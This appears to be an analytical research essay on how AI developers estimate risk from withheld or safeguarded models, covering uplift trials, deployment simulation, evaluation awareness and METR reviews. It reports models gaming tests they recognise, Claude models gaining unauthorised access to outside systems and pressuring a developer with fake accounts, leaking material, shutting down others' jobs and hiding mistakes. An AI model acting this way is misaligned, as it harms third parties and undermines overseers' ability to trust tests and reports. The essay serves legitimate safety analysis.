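Stopping at this point can be rational. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer sees a 60% chance that a model would give novices serious help. Releasing the model without safeguards would do harm of 100 if it can help them and none if it can't, while withholding it would lose 20 in benefits, so the developer withholds it. A perfect study would let the developer release the model if it proved harmless. That would cut the expected loss from 20 to 12, so the study is worth 8.

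If the developer now has safeguards that reduce the harm from 100 to 1, at a loss of 2 from blocked requests, it releases the model with them and its expected loss is 2.6. A perfect study could reduce this only to 1.8, by letting the developer remove the safeguards if the model is harmless. The study is now worth 0.8, a tenth of its former value, even though the developer knows no more about the model than before.

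Safeguards also make experience after release less informative. Suppose a dangerous model would have an 80% chance of causing a visible incident within a year without safeguards and a 4% chance with them, and a harmless model would cause none. One year without an incident would lower a 50% probability of danger to about 17% if the model had no safeguards, but only to 49% if it had them. The clean record would then be evidence that the model is safe with its safeguards, but little evidence that the safeguards are unnecessary.

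Unlike Bank L, which loses all its business with group B, a developer with safeguards keeps most of its users. The burden of an unresolved fear falls on people whose work the safeguards block, such as biologists. They might value the missing study more than the developer does.

### The studies that did happen

The most direct way to settle the CB-1 question is an uplift study of novices in a real laboratory, with a comparison group that has only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one such trial, using models of roughly Opus 4's generation. The models were less useful to novices than their scores on computer-based tests had indicated, which suggests that test scores alone may overstate the danger.

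But the trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with a language model would complete the core sequence of tasks. Biologists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27% in a companion survey. The work was considerably harder for novices than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. Participants could also choose which tasks to attempt, and had to complete some before starting others, so the results for individual tasks are hard to interpret.

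A trial needs many more people when success is rare. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a standard formula gives about 66 people per group to distinguish success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and about 106 per group to distinguish 12% and 27%. If the true rates were 5% and 10%, each group would need about 430 people, all working in a laboratory under supervision for several weeks or more.

By the time the results are ready, developers have moved on to newer models. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. According to the trial's paper, newer systems built for biology already make far fewer errors on some of the relevant tasks.

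Because of the delay, evidence that a model is safe goes out of date sooner than evidence that it is dangerous. If a trial shows that a model gives novices dangerous help, a more capable successor probably will too, but a finding that a model doesn't give such help is weak evidence about its successor. A developer that releases a stronger model every few months may therefore never have a current result that would justify removing its safeguards, even if every trial is fair and the developer accepts every result.

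Other developers are doing some of this work. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection reported a trial that compared two groups of novices on their plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. One group used an early version of Reflection's Beam model, and the other used another model, Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory, and the trial had too few participants for a statistically significant result. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

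The costly studies have not stopped altogether, but those completed so far have been too small or too far from laboratory work to settle the question. The only trial in a real laboratory tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. This would be a learning trap only if Anthropic's belief were wrong, and nobody has shown that it is. The best available check would be a clear result from a large trial of a current Mythos-class model, with the safeguards off and a comparison group.

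### The debate about keeping future models internal

Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November 2026 whether to keep all future frontier models internal. That would go well beyond the withholding of Mythos Preview, since partners could use that model from April and Anthropic released a public model of the same class in June.

How much the companies would learn about a withheld model depends on which risk they fear. Internal use would continue to produce evidence about whether a model deceives its operators or exceeds its authority. The tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk required no public release.

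If developers fear misuse by strangers, keeping a model internal would deprive them of much of the evidence that could correct them. After Fable 5's release, Anthropic learned of a bypass that its testers had not closed off, saw where its classifiers blocked harmless work, and could look for serious jailbreaks among real attempts. By September it had found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards. Strangers can't attack an internal model, so the company would have to estimate from tests alone how well its safeguards would hold.

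Anthropic offers its latest Mythos-class model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to approved cyberdefenders and life scientists, and the public version, Fable 5.2, runs on the same underlying model. An internal-only policy would end both kinds of access for future models. Anthropic and OpenAI could still learn from outside testers, but only if they gave those testers access to the withheld models.

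## What can tests without release establish?

OpenAI has tried a way to estimate how an unreleased model would behave with the public. Its researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. Bank L has no equivalent of this method, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

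### Replaying old conversations

The researchers pick conversations at random from a released model's traffic, cut each one off after a message from the user and have the new model answer. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. A separate AI model, the grader, checks them for kinds already on a list. If the grader flags a fault in 20 of 100,000 answers, the researchers forecast the same rate of that fault in the new model's answers to the public. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

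Williams and colleagues studied four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used about 700,000 of these, from after the release of GPT-5.4, to check the forecasts for that model. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI's own staff, users of its Codex programming tool, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People planning serious misuse may well be among those who opt out.

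The list had 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as help with violent crime, and nine concerned the model's conduct, such as inventing the result of a web search.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers registered three hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real outcomes.

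Two of the hypotheses compare the simulation with a simpler forecast. One forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The other uses "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had provoked misbehaviour before. OpenAI already tests new models on these, and the researchers converted the test scores into expected rates of misbehaviour based on how scores compared with real rates for three earlier models.

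| Hypothesis | Result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Simulation beats assuming no change | Not supported (p = 0.66). It did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average |
| Simulation beats challenging prompts | Better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but not a confirmatory result |
| No new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies | The audit of real conversations found none |

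The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage. The comparison with challenging prompts is not confirmatory because the researchers found and corrected an error in it after seeing the outcomes.

Another correction shows how much the comparison with the "no change" forecast depended on a single category. The researchers had recorded one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 replies when it was 268. The simulation had looked better on average than the "no change" forecast, though not significantly, but with the correct rate it looked slightly worse.

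A prediction of no change was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. In 11 categories, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change prediction in eight of them. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the challenging prompts did. Across three releases, 13 rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts for seven (54%). This gap slightly overstates the simulation's advantage, because three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties on extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures with either model. Counting each tie as half right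 would raise the challenging prompts' score from 54% to 65%. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4.

Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. These examples give the number of cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
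| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They write that they have since dealt with the likely cause, and that a perfect match between the two would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

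Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. A developer that relied on these forecasts would have underestimated its model's risk, which is the opposite of the error that keeps Bank L from lending.

### What a withheld model inherits from released ones

A developer can estimate how a new model will behave in public before releasing it, because it knows what people asked its last model and can run the new one on similar requests as often as it likes. Even without such simulation, GPT-5.2's record was a fair guide to GPT-5.4's behavior. So a developer that withholds a model still has evidence about it from the models it released.

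Replaying old conversations works best when the old and new models are similar. People used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for much the same things, so conversations with the older model were representative of those with the newer one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. Few people ask a weak model to find flaws in an operating system, because they know it will fail. If a developer replays that model's conversations with a much stronger one, it learns how the stronger model answers requests written for the weaker one, which include few of this kind.

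A developer that kept all its new models internal would run into this problem slowly. People would keep using its older public models, so its record of conversations would stay recent. But as the newest internal model pulled further ahead of the public ones, what people ask now would differ more from what they would ask if they could use the internal model.

Public chat data that is two years out of date and comes from different users can still help predict a model's misbehavior, though less accurately than the developer's own recent data. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to the much weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each responded to 100,000 of these conversations. The average forecast based on WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent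 data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Outside testers can use WildChat too, although developers rarely let them see a model's written reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misleading conduct from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

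Replays leave out everything that happens after the reply. The researchers simulated only one answer per conversation, so they did not see how a user might build on it, though in early trials longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The data also never include the harm that somebody later does with an answer, so even a perfect replay measures the model's behaviour and not its realised risk.

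Withholding a model also removes the final step of the method, comparing the forecast with what happens after release. OpenAI learned that its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low by releasing GPT-5.4 and counting the cases. If it had kept the model internal, it would not have found the error. It could still have checked how accurately it predicted its own staff's experience, and the researchers did some similar work with Codex.

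That work used about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. A programming assistant edits files and sends commands to other systems, so the researchers could not just replay the text. Running an untested model on live systems might have caused the damage they wanted to predict, so they had another AI model simulate those systems. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

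With all of these aids, a second AI model, GPT-5.4, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. But a more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Another advantage of replayed conversations over ordinary tests is that they don't look like tests. To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The format often revealed that a record was a test, for instance when a question read like an exam.

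A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested during it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. "Metagaming", the researchers' term for reasoning about how somebody is overseeing the model, appeared in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

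An example with invented figures shows how a model's ability to recognise a test can weaken a pass as evidence of safety. Suppose a safe model passes an alignment test 95% of the time. A dangerous model passes only 10% of the time if it mistakes the test for real use, but 95% of the time if it recognises the test and hides its faults. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is dangerous. The model then passes.

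| Share of tests a dangerous model recognises and games | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5.4% | 13% |
| 26.8% | 26% |
| 98.9% | 50% |

A pass is no evidence of safety if the model games every test it can recognise, but it still halves the probability of danger if the model games only the tests it comments on. Nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth, because a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it. A developer that assumes the model games every test it can recognise learns nothing from passes, so no number of them could bring its estimate of the danger down to the release threshold.

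Testers have already discarded clean results for this reason. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

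Good behavior in replayed conversations is stronger evidence than good behavior on a purpose-built test, because a model that can't tell a replay from real use can't behave well only in the replay. But most replayed conversations are about homework, recipes and code, so a model that would misbehave only when it had real power, such as control over its own training, would rarely get the opportunity.

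### Failures too rare to show up

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that at least one case appears in a simulation of 1 million conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

So the simulation would show no failures more than nine times in ten, even though the danger was real. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10 million with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 30 million conversations without a failure. In general, the number of conversations needed is three divided by the failure rate, because a run of that length would contain at least one failure 95% of the time.

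The same calculations show how a developer's belief would change. Suppose the developer thinks the model is as likely to have this fault as not.

| Conversations without a failure | Chance the fault would have shown itself | Probability that the model has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 47.5% |
| 10 million | 63% | 27% |
| 30 million | 95% | 5% |

These figures assume that the grader catches every case. If it catches half, the developer needs 60 million conversations. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. The researchers assumed only that it would detect something that occurred at least ten times, so their third hypothesis covers nothing rarer than about 1 reply in 35,000. The audit could miss a new fault just below that rate, even though the fault would appear about 280 times in every 10 million replies.

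A developer can test fewer conversations by sampling those where the failure is likely. Suppose it knows that the failure arises only in conversations about one subject, which make up 1 in 1,000 of the total. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10 million is then a rate of 1 in 10,000 among those conversations, and about 30,000 of them without a failure give the same assurance as 30 million chosen at random. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. It works only as well as the developer's guess about the subject. If half of the failures happen in other conversations, the tests cover only half of the risk, and a clean result provides no information about the rest.

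Tests confirm a common danger much faster than they rule out a rare one. In one set of cybersecurity tests in 2026, a model overstepped its limits in nine of 43 runs, enough to show a problem. If all 43 runs had been clean, the testers could have said with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 7%.

### Trials of whether a model helps novices

A replay shows what a model answers, but not what somebody could achieve with the answer. Researchers study that in uplift trials.

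The laboratory trial that appeared in February 2026 ran from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other, though chance could explain even that gap. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Models may therefore have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

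In several weeks of supervised laboratory work, only nine of 153 people completed the sequence, four of them with models. Suppose a developer had thought it equally likely that models make no difference and that they double the success rate. A four-to-five split is about two and a half times as likely if models make no difference as it is if they double the rate, so the result lowers the probability of doubling from 50% to about 29%. That is a real change, but a small one for the amount of work involved.

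Trials that test written plans have found larger effects. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with the model averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%. The two trials used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a larger effect on written plans is what one would expect if models help people write a good plan more than they help them carry it out.

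More recent results may be worse. In an October 2026 reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strict biological safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or whether the participants worked in a laboratory.

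Even a large and careful trial leaves out much of what determines the harm. Its participants are law-abiding volunteers who stop when the trial ends, whereas a determined attacker might keep trying for years. For safety and legal reasons, the volunteers work on harmless substitutes. A trial of novices shows nothing about people who already have training, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggested that those people gain the most. No trial can measure how many people would try to cause harm.

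### When a model outgrows the tests

A developer can also argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of doing serious damage. To make that argument, the developer needs tests hard enough for the model to fail.

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete on their own, and it is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest ones. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, or from about a day's work to more than a week's.

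In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on the trend in earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic, so here too evidence from earlier models helped answer a question that tests of the model itself had left open.

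### METR's verdict on Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines many of these kinds of evidence into one argument. It considers three ways the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe: misalignment, automating AI research, and helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The misalignment argument is the most formal of the three, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

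That argument rests partly on the claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. The company bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and tests of its current models. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that models' abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. Either would weaken what it infers from tests and earlier models.

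In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but they did not accept most of the report's argument. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

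The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions.

A finding of low risk based on limited capabilities will not last if capabilities keep growing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the same models with much more access to private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. As models pass such thresholds, a developer has to rely more on evidence that they are aligned and that its safeguards work, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

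How a developer should act on a verdict like this depends on its release rule. METR's October verdict would be enough to release a model if the rule requires only that the best estimate of the risk be low. If the developer must confidently rule out misalignment, no test result described so far would justify releasing a model.

A track record in public use can supply some of the missing confidence, but a withheld model can't build one. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

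### Tests that do damage themselves

Testing a model without releasing it can still be dangerous, because the model can reach the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left the models online. They were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

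In a fifth incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, during a test in which the model tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

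The incidents also show that a developer can have evidence without knowing it. Anthropic found three of its four cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but that search missed some transcripts. The fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe.

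It's hard to say how the models would have behaved if they had known that the systems were real. Anthropic judged their conduct misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. But a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so evaluation awareness can make a test overstate a danger as well as hide one.

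Isolating a test from the internet prevents this kind of damage, but makes the test less like real use and probably easier for the model to recognise as a test. OpenAI's simulated tools are a compromise, because the model seems to act on real systems but can't harm them. The simulation is least reliable when the new model acts very differently from the old one, because the original session then gives little guidance on how the real systems would have responded.

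Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic examined them after the incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why. The results should lower Anthropic's estimate of the danger if better training is the reason, but leave it roughly unchanged if the newer models were just quicker to notice that they were being tested.

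## What can restricted access, internal use and rivals' releases teach?

A developer that fears a model can test it and also let a few people use it. In an extension of Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model, Bank L can make a similar compromise by accepting members of group B with complete credit files and refusing the others.

### Lending only to people with complete files

Bank L has past records only for people with complete files, so for the others it relies on its initial guess about the variance.

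Once it has learned the variance for complete files, it will also lend to people with incomplete ones only if

σ̂²_ic ≤ ((ρ − 3μ) / Φ⁻¹(α))² − σ²_W − σ²_c

Here σ̂²_ic is the bank's estimate of the variance for incomplete files, and σ²_c is the variance it has learned for complete ones. In the earlier example, the mean return was 1, the loss limit −1, the tolerance 5% and group W's variance 1. If the variance for complete files is 1.2, the ceiling for incomplete ones is about 3.7.

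That is well above the ceiling of 2.33 that the bank first applied to group B as a whole, because profits from two sets of borrowers can now offset losses from a third. A bank that guesses 3 would therefore lend to everyone, so partial lending would end the trap even though the bank had learned nothing about people with incomplete files. A bank that guesses 4 would still refuse those people, see none of their returns and go on refusing. The trap would remain for them, as Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove it does for any guess above the ceiling.

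Data on complete files can't settle the question for the whole group, because the bank sees the same returns whatever the variance among the rest. If 70% of group B have complete files, with a variance of 1.2, the group's overall variance could be 1.2 or about 2.0, depending on whether the variance among the other 30% is 1.2 or 4.

This result depends on the bank treating the two groups of borrowers as unrelated. If it thought people with missing paperwork were otherwise much like everyone else, it could apply what it had learned to them too. An AI developer has less reason to generalise this way, because it vets users partly to exclude those who would do harm.

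### What vetted partners reveal

Anthropic set up classifiers to monitor how its partners used Mythos Preview, but did not use them to block any requests. According to Anthropic, the classifiers look for three kinds of request. The first kind, such as building a computer worm, is almost never innocent. The second, such as writing exploits, has legitimate uses but could do serious damage. The third, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is usually harmless. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and, in many or most cases, the second.

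This arrangement is like a bank approving applicants that its scoring system would have rejected, then watching what they do. Anthropic can see how often its classifiers would have interrupted real security work, and what the work was for. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly protected company network on its own, but their simulated networks had no active defences. Partners that try the model on their own networks can provide some evidence of how it performs against real systems with such defences.

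However, partner sessions reveal little about how well the classifiers catch attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier flags 90% of hostile sessions and 2% of harmless ones. If one partner session in 10,000 is hostile, fewer than one flag in 200 will be a real attack. If one public session in 100 is hostile, almost a third of flags will be real attacks, so a classifier that looks nearly useless among partners could look quite useful among the public. Even 100,000 partner sessions would include only about ten hostile ones, too few to measure the 90% detection rate with any precision.

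Vetting an organisation also doesn't guarantee that only its own staff will use its account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI access keys from its software vendors and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A restricted programme could therefore produce some evidence about unvetted users, but the developer would get it through a security failure.

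### What staff find that tests miss

Internal use of Mythos Preview exposed faults that Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review had missed. Among other things, the review team replayed a week of real staff requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals.

Anthropic reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. An early version of the model put internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted the model's training in response.

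The review was too short and too narrow to find these faults. Anthropic's automated tests did not imitate very long working sessions well, and the small group of testers could not match the variety of tasks that staff later gave the model. Clear cover-ups, in which the model hid something it had done wrong, were also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found them in fewer than one in a million programming sessions, so a test of 10,000 sessions would have at most a 1% chance of including one.

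Internal use can also raise a developer's estimate of risk by showing how much freedom staff give a model. Mythos Preview was less prone to unwanted actions than its predecessor, so staff gave it more freedom and checked it less often. Anthropic judged it to be its best-aligned model but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A test that gave both models the same powers would not have revealed this effect of growing trust.

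For misalignment, staff use may be more informative than public use. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the kinds of misalignment it considers are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through outside use. Staff therefore see the model in the setting where it could do the most damage. Bank L has no equivalent, since it can't lend to group B in private.

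Internal use reveals much less about misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied malicious accounts at Anthropic and found that 80% had misused Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and 69% had sought help developing attack tools, mostly malware. Staff may use the same programming tools, but few would seek that kind of help outside an authorised test. They also have jobs to lose and know that the company can watch them.

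### Who gets to see the internal evidence

A developer learns from internal use only if it examines the records. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists several channels, including informal observation by staff, automated review of Claude Code sessions, checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring. After the cybersecurity incidents later in the year, Anthropic extended automated review to most other internal work by its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Before that, some of this work presumably left records that no monitor checked.

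Outsiders see far less of internal systems. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these systems generate none of the user complaints, independent research and press coverage that public products attract. As they described the law in January 2026, California's SB 53 requires developers to send regulators confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and provides no independent way to check the summaries. Internal systems can also change continuously because no customers depend on a stable version, so even an accurate summary may soon be out of date.

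Outside reviewers get some of the missing evidence when a developer chooses to share it. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied a private document with some results from its internal monitoring. METR also drew on impressions of Claude Opus 4.6 from its public use. It could not have done so for a model that Anthropic kept internal. In the public version of its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed text it considered dangerous or commercially sensitive.

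Outsiders may not know why a developer has kept a model internal. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) attributes the decision not to release it to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. But in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. If so, the decision to keep Model 2 internal is no evidence that the company was too pessimistic about it.

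### The danger that remains in-house

A developer that withholds a model still has to guard it, unlike Bank L, which avoids all the risk of a loan by rejecting it. For this reason, METR recommends testing a model for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and securing its weights before developing a more powerful one.

People outside the company's own staff may also use models without the safeguards that public models have. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, although Anthropic used them with its public models throughout that period. A developer could be very careful about release and still leave such a gap.

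Withholding a model avoids only part of its risk if the developer still uses it in-house. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year if the developer releases it and a 2% chance if the developer only uses it in-house. Withholding it avoids one percentage point of risk, not three. A release threshold of 2.5% would still block the model, because the threshold applies only to the 3% risk from release.

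### Learning from other developers

In the lending model, only the bank itself sees its returns, but AI developers can learn more from each other. A developer can open an account with a rival, run its own tests on the rival's public model, and watch what happens once millions of people have it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain level of capability is dangerous to release, and a rival then releases a model at that level. If the capability is dangerous, the chance of visible serious harm within six months is 50%. If it isn't, the chance is 5%. Six months without such harm would lower the developer's estimate from 60% to about 44%, without the developer risking a release of its own.

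How much a developer should learn from a rival's release depends on how similar the two models are. If there were a 50% chance that the rival's model was comparable, and a quiet period was 95% likely if it wasn't, the estimate would fall only to about 53%. Stronger safeguards on the rival's model would weaken the evidence further.

The fact that a rival keeps selling its model is, alone, weaker evidence that the risk is low than the fact that a bank keeps lending. Bank L could infer something from Bank H's continued lending because Bank H would lose money if it were wrong, but an AI company can keep making money from a model that harms other people. The rival may also have a looser release threshold, or may not have noticed the harm.

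Open-weight models come closest to a trial without safeguards, because anyone can download them and train away their refusals. A cautious developer can do this in its own laboratory to see what the models can do without refusals. But when people run a model on their own computers, no company has a log of their requests. Evidence of misuse has to come from victims, police or security firms, who may not know which model an attacker used. If the open model is also weaker than the withheld one, a year with few reports of misuse is weak evidence about the stronger model's risk.

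Capabilities can also spread through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) includes distillation among activities tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. If a rival copied a restricted model's abilities and released the result, the original developer would get evidence about public use that it had not chosen to seek.

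All of this requires somebody to release a comparable model. The equivalent in the lending model is Bank H, which is willing to serve group B at a higher price. If the leading AI developers all kept the same class of models internal, as some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, none of them could learn from the others' public users. Each could still test its own models, but they could all hold the same mistaken belief about the public.

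### What misuse reports count

Developers publish some of what they learn about misuse, so a company that withholds a model can read about attackers who used other models. These reports describe methods better than they measure how common misuse is.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They also scored each account on the threat its user posed, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

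Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, riskier accounts would need to have become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to less risky ones. That is a large change, so some of the rise is probably real. But the 832 accounts include only those with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues don't say how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed, and their scores don't predict whether an attack would succeed.

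Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. In most of the cyber operations described, AI directly carried out or coordinated attacks. Yet only 6.5% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used a model to move between machines inside a victim's network. These figures measure different things over different periods, but someone who read only the September cases could easily overestimate how often attackers let AI run live operations.

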